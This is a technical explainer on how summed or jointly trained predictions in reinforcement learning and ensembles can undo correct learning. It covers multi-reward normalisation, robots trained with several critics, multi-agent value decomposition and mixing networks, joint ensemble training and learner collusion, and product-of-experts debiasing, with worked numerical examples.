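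The training curves suggest that the two rewards competed. The models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 training steps, and the reward for correctness dropped during the same period. This is a loss of earlier ability, but it can happen without a summed prediction. Neither method trains a value network, and both calculate advantages by comparing answers with one another instead of comparing a reward with a learned forecast. Liu and colleagues reported reward curves and final scores, which can't show whether a particular correct prediction was weakened.

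Changing the reward helped more than normalising it. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, higher than before training. Like a conjunctive feature, this reward depends on two conditions together, so the model earns nothing for a short wrong answer. However, 12.3% of its answers were too long, compared with 0.2% when the model earned the length reward regardless of correctness.

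Separate normalisation has since spread to other tasks. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions using a search engine.

### Separate critics for robots

Robots often learn from a dozen or more reward terms. Many training methods use a *critic*, a network that learns the value function of the robot's current policy and helps evaluate its actions. The designer can train one critic on the total reward, or group the terms and train a separate critic for each group. Each separate critic learns from its own TD error, and the designer combines the resulting advantages to train the policy.

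Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, taught a simulated humanoid to stand up using four critics, one for each group of reward terms. The groups covered the task itself, the style of the movement, its smoothness and remaining upright afterwards. The robot succeeded in 94.2% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on which of four terrains it was on, but never succeeded on any of them when trained with a single critic.

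In *PUMA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross obstacles, using three reward groups and three critics. Replacing the three critics with one lowered success only slightly on stepping stones, from 98.7% to 96.8%. On the steepest walls, success fell from 96.2% to 45.7% when the robot had to cross a gap and from 94.7% to 19.9% when it had to climb onto a platform.

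Unlearning probably doesn't explain these differences. All the critics evaluate the robot's current policy, so accurate predictions add up to the correct total. The single critics, like the shared-error network that van Seijen and colleagues tested, made no separate predictions that could be unlearned.

A more likely explanation is that separate critics stop one group of rewards from overwhelming another. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control* normalises each group's advantage before adding them, so a group with small rewards can still influence the policy. Its single-critic version can't normalise the groups separately, so the two versions differ in both critics and normalisation. *PUMA* adds the advantages first and normalises their sum, so its comparison is better evidence for the benefit of separate critics. Wang and colleagues adopted separate critics to improve value estimates when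 some rewards arrive at every step and others only occasionally.

Several similar systems also use separate critics for different rewards. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) gives a skateboarding robot one critic for pushing, one for gliding, and one for rewards that help the policy work on a real robot. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) gives the timing of a robot's footsteps its own critic because those rewards are relatively sparse. *APEX* (2025) separates imitating an expert's movements from completing the task, partly to reduce the time spent adjusting reward weights.

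A later comparison shows how easily the benefit can be overstated. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a humanoid to reach for targets, once with a single critic and once with separate critics for walking and reaching. In the first evaluation, the robot with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times as fast. But that evaluation held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic robot had learned to move its fingers. When Yardımcı let it move them, the robot with separate critics was only 1.3 times as fast. Each version had only one training run, and the runs also differed in their update rules, training tasks and reward weights, so even the smaller difference may not come from the critics.

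All three comparisons measured final performance. An experimenter could adapt the controlled test described earlier by switching accurate separate critics to one shared error, capping the total reward, and then checking each critic when the cap doesn't apply.

### Auxiliary losses

An *auxiliary loss* trains a network on an additional task, such as predicting the next camera image, to help it learn useful features. Unlike an auxiliary reward, it adds nothing to the reward that the value function predicts. It can still make a correct value estimate wrong by changing the features that the two tasks share.

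Suppose a network computes one internal feature $h$, which should help it predict both a reward $r$ and some other quantity $y$. Its two forecasts are $ah$ and $bh$, and training minimises the sum of their squared errors:

$$L = (r - ah)^2 + (y - bh)^2.$$

Each forecast has its own target, and the network never adds the forecasts together. But both errors change the shared feature. With a learning rate of $\eta$, which absorbs the factor of 2, a step of gradient descent on $h$ is

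$$\Delta h = \eta\,[\,a(r - ah) + b(y - bh)\,].$$

Let $a$, $b$, $h$ and the reward all be 1, and let the other target be 0. The reward forecast is correct, while the other forecast is too high by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the feature falls to 0.9, and so does the reward forecast if $a$ stays at 1. The second task has therefore undone correct learning about the reward.

If $a$ and $b$ stay at 1, the feature settles at 0.5, as the barista's weights do. The cause is a *gradient conflict*, in which two losses push a shared weight in different directions. If the network can also adjust $a$ and $b$, it can make both forecasts accurate by raising $a$ to restore the reward forecast and lowering $b$ to zero.

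Giving each task its own internal features would prevent the conflict but not overexpectation, which can occur between predictors that share no weights.

Gradient conflict can also occur when several critics share internal layers, even if each has its own output and error. Yardımcı suggests that separate critics might reduce this interference, and so protect skills that a robot learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, but has not tested this.

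## Agents and action parts trained on the sum of their values

Training separate critics requires separate rewards, but a team of agents often receives only one shared reward. A single learner could choose actions for the whole team, but five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Each agent could instead learn as if the team's reward were its own. Its reward would then change for reasons it can't observe, such as a teammate trying something new.

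A *value decomposition network* (VDN) is a compromise. Each agent has a network that receives only that agent's observations and outputs a number for each of its actions, called a *utility*. During training, the program adds the utilities of the chosen actions and treats the sum as the team's Q-value. It then trains all the networks on one TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'} U_i(o_i',a') - \sum_i U_i(o_i,a_i).$$

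Here $U_i$ is the utility function of agent $i$, $o_i$ is what the agent has observed so far, $a_i$ is its action, and a prime marks the next step. The sum is highest when each agent takes the action that maximizes its own utility, so the agents can act separately after training.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* reports that training agents on the sum of their values worked much better than either alternative in a range of two-player tasks. A single learner for both players tended to leave one "lazy". Once one player had a useful policy, the other's exploration lowered the team's reward, so that second player learned to do little.

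### What a utility means

The update works as it does in the barista example, with agents in place of customers, but a utility need not be an accurate forecast on its own. VDN's designers did not require the utilities to be Q-values for any particular reward. You could add 10 to all of one agent's utilities and subtract 10 from all of another's without changing the sum or either agent's choices. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat a utility only as a way to rank an agent's actions. A fall in a utility undoes correct learning only if the utility was an accurate forecast before the fall.

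Suppose two robots can each press a button or wait, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them presses. If all four pairs of actions are equally frequent, the average reward is 0.75. The average is 1 when a given robot presses and 0.5 when that robot waits, so the best additive fit assigns each robot's press a value 0.5 higher than waiting.

| Robots that press | Reward | Best additive forecast | Error |
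|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Utilities of 0.625 for pressing and 0.125 for waiting produce these forecasts. The sum is too high when both robots press, but robots trained together from the start never had accurate separate forecasts for later training to undo. If they had always pressed together, each robot's utility for pressing would have risen from 0 to 0.5, as in overshadowing.

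Overexpectation requires a different training history, such as one in which each robot first trains alone and learns that pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. The designer then trains them as a team in which both always press, using the sum of their utilities to predict the team's reward. The sum is 2 at first but the reward is 1, so training lowers each robot's utility for pressing from 1 to 0.5.

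A designer who builds a team from agents first trained alone should therefore watch for overexpectation. None of the studies in this section trained agents alone until their predictions were accurate, combined them, and then tested them alone again.

An additive fit can also cause a bad choice without any unlearning. Suppose each press reduces the team's reward by 0.2, so the team gets 0.8 if one robot presses and 0.6 if both do. If all four pairs of actions are equally frequent, the fitted value of each press is 0.3, so both robots press and the team gets 0.6 instead of 0.8. The fitted value depends on how often the partner presses. If the partner presses a fraction $q$ of the time, pressing is worth $0.8 - q$ more than waiting on average, which is negative when $q$ is above 0.8.

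### Good actions that partners fail to match

An agent may also undervalue an action that works only if its partner does the same. *UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem, called *relative overgeneralisation*, in a small hunting task. Two agents stand next to their prey, and each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team earns $r$ if both try and loses $p$ if only one does, and the episode ends in either case.

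Let $q$ be the partner's chance of trying, and ignore future rewards, which the agents estimate at about zero early in training. Trying then brings an average of $qr - (1-q)p$, while moving brings $-qp$. Trying gets the lower utility when

$$r < p\left(\frac{1}{q} - 2\right).$$

The condition Gupta and colleagues derived also includes a term for future rewards, which makes the problem worse if moving leads to states with positive value.

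| Partner's chance of trying | Penalty above which trying has the lower utility |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (all three actions equally likely) | $r$ |
| 3/8 | $1.5r$ |
| 3/7 | $3r$ |
| More than 1/2 | None |

The problem reinforces itself. Once the agents prefer to move, each tries less often, so trying becomes even less worthwhile for the other.

With a reward of 1, a penalty of 2 and random actions, trying earns an agent −1 on average and moving earns it −0.67. Both agents trying together would earn 1, but the best additive forecast for that joint action is about −1.22. The sum is therefore too low for the good joint action, whereas in overexpectation it is too high for the compound. Joint attempts produce positive errors that raise both utilities, but one agent tries alone four times as often as both try together, and those failures outweigh the successes.

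Relative overgeneralisation doesn't require a summed prediction either. If each agent learned separately from the team's reward, it would find the same averages of −1 and −0.67 and still prefer to move. It also doesn't require an agent to lose an accurate forecast, because trying is worse on average when the partner acts at random, though a partner that tried more often would help.

Gupta and colleagues used this idea to train agents on the target task together with variants that have different rewards and penalties. During exploration, the agents sometimes follow policies for variants they have already solved, which makes them attempt the catch together more often. The method changes which joint actions the agents learn from, but it still adds their utilities.

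In a harder version of the hunt, eight agents chased three prey, and at least three agents had to attempt a catch at once for it to succeed. A catch earned 1, and an attempt by only one or two agents brought a penalty. VDN learned the task with a penalty of 0 or 0.004 but failed at 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016, while the new method succeeded at every penalty. Relative to the reward, VDN failed at far smaller penalties than the small task would suggest. Gupta and colleagues point out that the larger hunt requires more agents to coordinate and does not end after a failed attempt, so the thresholds from the small task don't apply to it.

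They found a similar pattern in battles from the video game StarCraft II. VDN won almost every battle on the tested maps when the penalty for losing a unit was half the reward for destroying an enemy unit. When the penalty equaled the reward, VDN failed on many maps. The new method did better, but it requires the designer to know which events bring rewards and how much each is worth. It also has to learn a separate value for each kind of event, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

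### One action split into parts

A single robot raises the same problem if its action has many parts. *REValueD* (Ireland and Montana, 2024) uses a simulated dog with 38 action parts, each with three settings. A separate Q-value for every whole action would require about $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ values per state. One utility per setting requires only 114 values, which the program can add or average.

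Ireland and Montana compare how the two rules affect maximisation bias. They make the same assumption as Thrun and Schwartz, that errors are independent and spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$. If part $i$ has $n_i$ settings and there are $N$ parts, a summed target is too high by an average of

$$\gamma b \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i-1}{n_i+1}.$$

With averaging, the bias is this amount divided by $N$. Without splitting the action, the bias is $\gamma b\,(M-1)/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of whole actions. Ireland and Montana prove that summing never gives a lower bias than not splitting (their Theorem 3), and that averaging never gives a higher one. Both rules increase the variance of the target. The table applies their formulas to parts with three settings each, with $b$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 1.

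| Rule | Bias, 2 parts | Variance, 2 parts | Bias, 38 parts | Variance, 38 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Q-value per whole action | 0.8 | 0.033 | 1 | About 0 |
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 0.3 | 19 | 5.7 |
| Mean of utilities | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The advantage of averaging depends on the assumption that errors in the utilities are equally large under both rules. To represent the same Q-value, averaged utilities must be $N$ times as large as summed ones. If their errors grew in proportion, the two rules would have the same bias and variance.

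In simulated control tasks, summing generally performed worse than averaging. Ireland and Montana attribute this to summing's higher bias, but larger updates may also have contributed. They used the same training settings throughout, and if all 38 utilities rise by 0.01, a summed forecast rises by 0.38 and an averaged one by 0.01.

Averaging the button-pressing robots' utilities would have prevented the unlearning, because the mean of 1 and 1 is already the correct forecast for the pair. But averaging would cause the opposite error if the rewards did add. Suppose each robot earns 1 for a separate job. The mean forecast for the pair is then 1 but the reward is 2, so training would raise both utilities to 2, which is too high for either robot working alone.

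To reduce the variance, Ireland and Montana average the utilities from ten copies of the network. They prove that this leaves the bias unchanged, but their proof takes the highest utility in each copy before averaging. Their method averages first, which should reduce the bias too. In the task where the dog runs, the mean score over ten training runs rose from 626 with one network to 751 with ten. In a timing test, training with the full method took about a quarter longer than with a single network.

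The full method, which scored 821, also discourages large changes to any one utility. This addresses a different problem, in which a part's good choice loses utility because the other parts chose badly. Ireland and Montana showed this problem in a task with a single decision, which gave a reward of 1 if every part chose its best setting and −1 otherwise. They started the last part's best setting at a utility of 1 and all the other utilities near 0. Because the other parts rarely all chose correctly, most updates lowered the one utility that was already right, and the last part came to choose its best setting less often. Discouraging large changes slowed this decline, especially when there were more parts and settings.

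Here, as in overexpectation, a shared error undoes correct learning. But the forecast was too high because the other parts had chosen badly, whereas in overexpectation it is too high because several accurate forecasts are added together.

### Mixing functions for values that do not add

A designer can replace the sum with a function that represents more kinds of team reward. The table shows four mixing functions applied to two small tasks: the robots with free button presses, and the two-agent hunt with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2.

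| Mixing function | Fits the button task | Fits the hunt | Agents can choose separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | No | Yes |
| Monotonic network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum of terms for pairs of agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of shortfalls with a variable weight | As closely as required | Yes | Yes |

QMIX, a widely used successor to VDN, has a *monotonic* mixing network, meaning that its output never falls when a utility rises. Each agent can therefore still choose its own best action. In the button task, pressing can have a utility of 1 for each robot, and the network's forecast can level off at 1. A mixer that had already learned this would leave the robots' solo forecasts intact. A mixer that began by adding the solo forecasts would lower them at first, while it was still learning.

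A monotonic network can't fit the hunt's rewards, because trying should raise the team's value if the partner also tries and lower it otherwise. Buzzard (2025), in *PairVDN*, gives the example of cars at a crossroads, where going is good unless another car goes too. His method arranges the agents in a ring and learns a value for each pair of neighbours' actions. These pairwise values work like conjunctive features, but they may still not fit a reward that requires three agents to act at once.

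The agents can no longer choose separately, because each one's action affects two terms. A central program has to find the best combination of actions, which takes time proportional to the number of agents times the cube of the number of actions. For 16 agents with four actions each, that is on the order of 1,000 operations, whereas checking every joint action would mean evaluating about 4.3 billion.

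Buzzard tested the pairwise method on 16 simulated boxes that earn more reward the higher they climb on one another. In long episodes without rotation, it averaged 1.294, compared with 1.258 for VDN, 1.225 for random actions and 1.033 for QMIX, which was unstable. Its lead over VDN was 0.036, only slightly more than the standard deviations between episodes (0.032 and 0.026). All the methods did poorly on the other two tasks, which Buzzard attributes mainly to the simple networks he used.

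Baisero and colleagues allow a more flexible fit while letting the agents choose separately. They measure how far each agent's utility falls short of that agent's best, add up the shortfalls, and multiply the total by a positive weight $w$ that depends on the joint action:

$$Q(a) = b + w(a)\sum_i \left[U_i(a_i) - \max_{a'} U_i(a')\right].$$

Here $b$ is the value of the best joint action. In the hunt, let trying have utility 0, moving have utility −1, and $b = 1$. A weight of 3 when one agent moves gives $1 - 3 = -2$, and a weight of 0.5 when both move gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so all the forecasts are exact.

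The version they tested keeps the VDN or QMIX forecast and adds a correction of this kind. On nine StarCraft II scenarios with five runs each, it improved on both original methods. It also did slightly better overall than QPLEX, an earlier method with similar flexibility, and trained more stably. For battles with 20 units on each side, the mixing network for corrected VDN had 133,000 to 138,000 parameters, compared with 846,000 to 882,000 for QPLEX. Corrected QMIX had more than 700,000, but it performed best on three difficult layouts of a cooperative cooking game.

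Agents with a flexible mixing function may still not learn the right action. In the formula above, the agents' current favourite joint action always has the highest forecast. If both hunters begin by preferring to move, the forecast for trying together can't exceed the forecast for moving until their preferences change. Tao, Wang and colleagues study when agents get stuck like this in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They call a joint action a *stable point* if it remains the favourite after the program refits its utilities with that action as the favourite.

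They find that QPLEX can have several stable points that are not optimal. In some tasks, the best action is not stable under Weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem no better than the one currently rated highest. Under ResQ, only the best action is stable, but other equally good fits rate different actions highest, so the agents can find the best action and then stop choosing it.

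Tao and colleagues propose choosing actions in several rounds. A separate network estimates the value of each joint action without splitting it. After a first choice $\bar a$, the next round trains a monotonic mixer on the improvement over that choice, with anything worse set to zero:

$$\max\{Q(a) - Q(\bar a),\,0\}.$$

In the hunt, if both agents first choose to move, the next target is 1 for trying together and 0 for everything else. This removes the penalty for trying alone, so trying has the higher average as long as the partner sometimes tries. The rounds stop when the estimated value no longer improves.

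Tao and colleagues tested this on a hunt with eight agents, where it took at least two to make a catch. All the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty rose to 2 and then 5, agents trained with most earlier methods stopped trying to catch the prey, while the new method still performed best. On standard StarCraft II battles, the new method was best or tied for best in six scenarios, QMIX in three and QPLEX in one. QMIX suits these battles fairly well because one agent's action at a single step has little effect on the result.

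The extra rounds require the program to train a separate network for joint actions, and each agent must receive the whole team's previous choice before it can choose again. The method also depends on finding good joint actions during exploration. In randomly generated one-step games, it always found the best joint action with three agents and five actions. With five agents and eight actions, positive rewards were often too rare for it to find, although it still did better than the other methods.

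## Ensembles trained through their combined output

Agents in a team each supply part of a forecast, but the members of an ensemble usually all predict the same quantity. If each member is already accurate, adding their outputs can cause overexpectation, but averaging them does not. Suppose three networks have each learned separately that a reward is 1. If their outputs are added, the forecast is 3, and training on the error in the sum lowers each network's prediction to 1/3. Averaging them instead gives a forecast of 1, so there is no error to correct.

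Most ensembles of neural networks average their members' predictions, so they don't start with overexpectation. But Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) show in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that members trained through their average can still be very inaccurate individually, because their errors can cancel out in the average.

### Fitting the members of a sum

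Adding members can cause problems even before any of them has learned anything. Suppose three members start at 0, the target is 1, and each member corrects the whole error in every round.

| Round | Sum before | Error | Each member after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | −8 | −5 |

After the first round, each member alone matches the target, so their sum is three times the target and overexpectation begins. Each of the three members then corrects for the whole error, so the sum overshoots by more each round. The factor derived earlier, $1-k\eta$, is −2 here, meaning the error doubles and changes sign every round. If each member instead corrected a third of the error, the sum would reach the target in one round. If each corrected a tenth, the error would shrink by 30% per round.

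*Boosting* avoids the problem by adding members in turn. As Jeffares and colleagues describe it, each new member is trained to reduce the errors of the existing ones. If the first member fits the target of 1 exactly, the second gets a target of 0 and adds nothing. If each member can capture only 60% of its target, the first predicts 0.6, the second 0.24 and the third 0.096, for a sum of 0.936. The second member's 0.24 is a poor forecast of the reward because its target was only the remainder, 0.4. Earlier members don't change when a new one is added, so what they learned isn't undone.

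Designers often add only a fraction of each new member's output. If they add a tenth, and each member fits its target exactly, it takes 22 members to bring the remaining error below 10% of its starting value. Adding a fraction helps when a member fits badly. If noise leads the first member to predict 1.5 instead of 1, adding its full output makes the sum too high by 0.5. Adding a tenth makes the sum 0.15, and later members can still supply the rest.

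### Independent and joint training

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be trained independently, with a separate loss for each member, or jointly, with one loss on the mean. Jeffares and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using eight network designs. They scored every ensemble on its averaged probabilities, regardless of training method. Independent training scored higher for all eight designs, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points, even though joint training directly optimizes the mean that people will use. The table shows four of the designs.

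| Members | Independent training: accuracy (%) | Joint training: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18 networks | 68.10 | 62.74 |
| Three ResNet-34 networks | 73.11 | 68.91 |
| Three DenseNet networks | 70.62 | 60.81 |
| Five SqueezeNet networks | 56.25 | 42.69 |

To explain the difference, they split the ensemble's loss into two parts. For squared error, with members' forecasts $f_i$, mean $a$ and target $y$,

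$$(a - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left[\,\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \sum_i (f_i - a)^2\right].$$

The ensemble's loss is the average individual loss minus the *diversity*, which is how widely the members' predictions spread around their mean. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this equation in the 1990s, and Jeffares and colleagues extended it to any loss function that can be differentiated twice. The next table applies it to two members with a target of 1.

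| Members' forecasts | Average individual loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 and −9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Joint training treats all three pairs as perfect. Independent training accepts only the first.

A single setting, $\beta$, moves between the two methods:

$$L_\beta = \text{average individual loss} - \beta \times \text{diversity}.$$

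Training is independent when $\beta$ is 0 and joint when it is 1. At 0.9, the forecasts 11 and −9 have a loss of 10, so training would still move them closer together. Above 1, moving the forecasts apart lowers the loss without limit. At 1.1, the same pair has a loss of −10, and a pair farther apart would have an even lower loss. Jeffares and colleagues prove that no minimum then exists for any loss function that can grow without limit.

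### Members whose errors cancel

If one member raises its forecast by 10 and another lowers its own by 10, their mean stays the same, so the joint loss creates no pressure to undo the shift. Jeffares and colleagues call this *learner collusion*, though the term does not imply any agreement between the members.

They looked for three signs of it in ensembles of small networks on four tables of data, such as weather records. The first was too much diversity. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ but rose steeply near 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. The second sign was a constant offset in each member. Subtracting every member's average offset from the mean left the ensemble's forecasts unchanged but removed about half of the diversity under joint training. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from some members always predicting high and others always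 predicting low.

The third test removed members after training. If three jointly trained members predict 4, −1 and 0, their mean is 1, and removing the first changes it to −0.5. If three independent members predict 1.1, 0.9 and 1, the mean is also 1, but removing the first lowers it only to 0.95. Jeffares and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each model. The error increased most when $\beta$ was close to 1 and hardly changed at other values.

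They show that, for squared error, training with an intermediate $\beta$ is equivalent to training each member separately on an exaggerated target. If the real target is 1 and the ensemble predicts 0.8, each member's target is 1.2 when $\beta$ is 0.75, and 2.8 when it is 0.99. This may explain why diversity rose so suddenly.

Cancelling errors do not always hurt the ensemble on new data. On one of the four datasets, about Facebook posts, the ensemble's error barely changed, perhaps because a single feature contained almost all the useful information. In image classification, however, joint training made the gap between training and test loss much larger. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that the members' apparent diversity on the training data does not carry over to new images.

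They also tried leaving out random members at each training step, so that no member could depend on another to cancel its error. Diversity fell, but the ensemble did no better, because each member trained on less data and became weaker.

This can all happen without overexpectation. In overexpectation, a negative error pushes every prediction down, but here some members end too high and others too low. These members also didn't unlearn anything, since they trained together from the start and never had accurate forecasts of their own. In both cases, though, the error is computed only from the combination. You can't tell from an error in the mean which member is too high, just as joint visits can't change how much more the barista expects from A than from B.

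### Joint training of language models

A later study, *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026), finds the same failure in language models but explains it differently. The researchers trained ensembles of eight *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. They used four base models and about 170,000 training questions. The loss for each question was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so guessing among four answers gives a loss of 1.39.

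They used the same family of losses as Jeffares and colleagues, which mixes the ensemble's loss with the average loss of its individual members. The table shows the results on the training questions for one base model, Qwen3-4B.

| Weight on individual loss | Ensemble loss | Average individual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (joint) | 0.2610 | 4.3658 |
| 1% | 0.1566 | 0.3840 |
| 10% | 0.0199 | 0.0607 |
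| 20% | 0.0101 | 0.0253 |
| 30% | 0.0835 | 0.1332 |
| 100% (independent) | 0.0039 | 0.0051 |

One badly fitted member accounts for the poor result at 30%. Individually, the jointly trained members were far worse than guessing, although together they gave the correct answer a typical probability of 77%. With another base model, three of the eight members gave the same answer to every question in one test.

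Joint training was also the worst method at reducing the ensemble's loss on the training questions, which was the only thing it was meant to reduce. Lin and colleagues therefore blame the training process and not a failure to generalise. When an ensemble averages probabilities, the correction that a member receives depends on its share of the total probability for the correct answer:

$$r_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

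If one member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their shares are also 0.99 and 0.01. The member that most needs correction gets almost none, a problem Lin and colleagues call *responsibility starvation*. With independent training, each would have a share of one half. In an ensemble of eight, putting a 10% weight on the individual losses guarantees each member a share of at least 0.0125, however wrong it is.

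In one test, they trained members jointly for one pass through the data, then added the individual losses with a weight of 10%. Within about 20 steps the members' losses moved much closer together, and the ensemble's training loss then fell below that of a copy that continued with joint training. Starvation was worse in larger ensembles. When they doubled the number of members to 16 on Llama 3.2-3B, the loss on new questions rose from 0.61 to 0.96 with joint training, but fell from 0.43 to 0.39 with the 10% weight.

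These results come from one training run per setting, but joint training was the least accurate method on all four base models. The best method on new questions was less clear, as three of the four models did best with some mixture of the two losses.

Starvation can't be the whole explanation, because it depends on averaging the members' probabilities. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training still did badly when the ensemble instead averaged the members' *scores*, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. In that case, every member's scores receive the same correction, however wrong that member is.

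Lin and colleagues also show that good members are partly protected from starvation. If every member gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9, each receives at least 90% of an equal share. Training the members separately and then jointly should therefore cause less starvation than training them jointly from the start. In their experiments, the more capable base models needed less weight on the individual losses, which is consistent with this but does not test it directly.

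### Where joint training helps

Joint training can work better when no single member could do the task alone. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a yes-or-no label is certain in two quarters of a square and random in the other two. No single member of the simple kind they used can represent this, but a team can if half its members respond to one coordinate and half to the other. Joint training runs that found this arrangement had a slightly lower loss on new data than runs with a 1% weight on the individual losses (0.362 against 0.376). But 14 of 24 joint runs were still stuck in a worse arrangement after the normal training time, and 9 still were after five times as long. With the 1% weight, all 24 runs found the better arrangement early.

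In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026), ten small networks trained jointly beat ten trained independently, both on handwritten digits and on an artificial task with spirals. The best joint ensembles roughly matched one larger network. Weak members may also explain why joint training did better here. Each network was too small to do well alone, so dividing the work could help more than it hurt.

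The largest improvement comes from brain recordings. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise speech sounds from the magnetic fields around a listener's head. A single recording is very noisy, so they combined 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound. With 100 recordings per sound, training on single recordings and averaging the probabilities afterwards gave 11.3% accuracy. Averaging the network's scores across the group during training, before calculating the loss, gave 64.1%. Averaging the recordings themselves before giving them to the network gave 56.5%.

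Training on averaged scores was best in six of seven settings. The exception was when the participant imagined saying digits, where it reached 41.8% and averaging afterwards reached 52.6%. The network's confidence in its answers for single recordings became less reliable in every case checked, while the answers themselves were correct more often for speech sounds and less often for words.

Özdogan and colleagues argue that their success counts against collusion as an explanation, because if the ensemble's loss stays the same, any increase in diversity raises individual loss by the same amount. They are right about this trade-off, which means that the joint loss permits cancelling errors but does not favour them. The experiment is weaker evidence, since all the recordings went through one network. Separate members can have opposite offsets, with one always predicting high and another always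 predicting low, but a single network can't. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the first version averaged probabilities and the second averaged scores.

A designer can also avoid cancellation by training on the best member's output instead of the average. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) does this with a group of decoders, programs that repair messages damaged in transmission. The loss is that of whichever decoder does best, so two opposite errors can't add up to a good result. This ensemble had the lowest error rate among the related decoders in the comparison.

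A more cautious option is to train each member on its own loss and use the whole ensemble's performance only to choose the training settings. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, did this on image, graph, tabular and text tasks. For instance, they stopped training when the ensemble stopped improving, even if some members had already begun to overfit. Tuning for the ensemble generally matched or improved on tuning each member separately, though the size of the benefit varied widely.

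### Training beside a predictor of the shortcut

Sometimes a designer wants a model to unlearn a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, if a program classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and nine in ten of the training reviews that mention a certain actor are favourable, the actor's name is a shortcut. The designer can train a *bias predictor* that uses only the shortcut, fix its weights, and add its output to the main model's during training. After training, the designer removes the bias predictor and uses the main model alone.

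The usual way to combine them is a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) writes this as a sum of logarithms:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

where $p$ is the main model's list of probabilities, $b$ is the bias predictor's, and softmax does the rescaling. With two possible answers, this multiplies the odds.

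Suppose the main model has also learned the shortcut. Given only the actor's name, each model correctly puts the odds of a favourable review at 9 to 1. Together they put the odds at 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, but only 90% of these reviews are favourable. This is overexpectation in the log odds. Since the bias predictor can't change, training corrects the whole excess by changing the main model, whose odds for the actor's name fall to even. If both models learned from the shared error at equal rates, each would end at 3 to 1, and the main model would keep half of the shortcut, measured in log odds.

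If the main model has not yet learned the shortcut, the same design produces blocking. The bias predictor already accounts for the actor's name, so on average there is no error left for the main model to learn it from. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model first, then keeps it fixed while the main model trains. The weak model finds shortcuts by itself, so the designer doesn't have to know them in advance. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023) trains both models at the same time, but lets the bias predictor learn only from its own loss.

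The bias predictor also changes how much each example affects the main model's training. If the main model starts at even odds, a favourable review that mentions the actor produces an error of 0.1 instead of 0.5, while an unfavourable one produces an error of −0.9 instead of −0.5. A review that the shortcut gets wrong therefore has nine times the effect of one it gets right, whereas the two would have equal effects without the bias predictor. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains that the method works by making smaller updates on examples that the bias predictor gets right.

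Multiplying the odds is correct only if the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known, which *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* assumes in its justification. If warm praise and the actor's name always occur in the same reviews, the bias predictor accounts for both. A main model that has learned to recognise praise would then unlearn this too, even though praise is a good reason to call a review favourable. *Guide the Learner* (2023) raises a similar concern that training only on the bias predictor's output can undermine useful examples. It proposes also comparing how much the two models rely on each word.

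Researchers test the method by running the main model alone on *challenge sets*, examples on which the shortcut fails. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) trains bias predictors of several sizes and keeps the one whose main model does best on such a set. Choosing a bias predictor this way requires knowing the shortcut, because a designer can't build a challenge set without that knowledge. *Look to the Right* (2022) applies the method to question answering, where the shortcut is the answer's position relative to words that the passage shares with the question.

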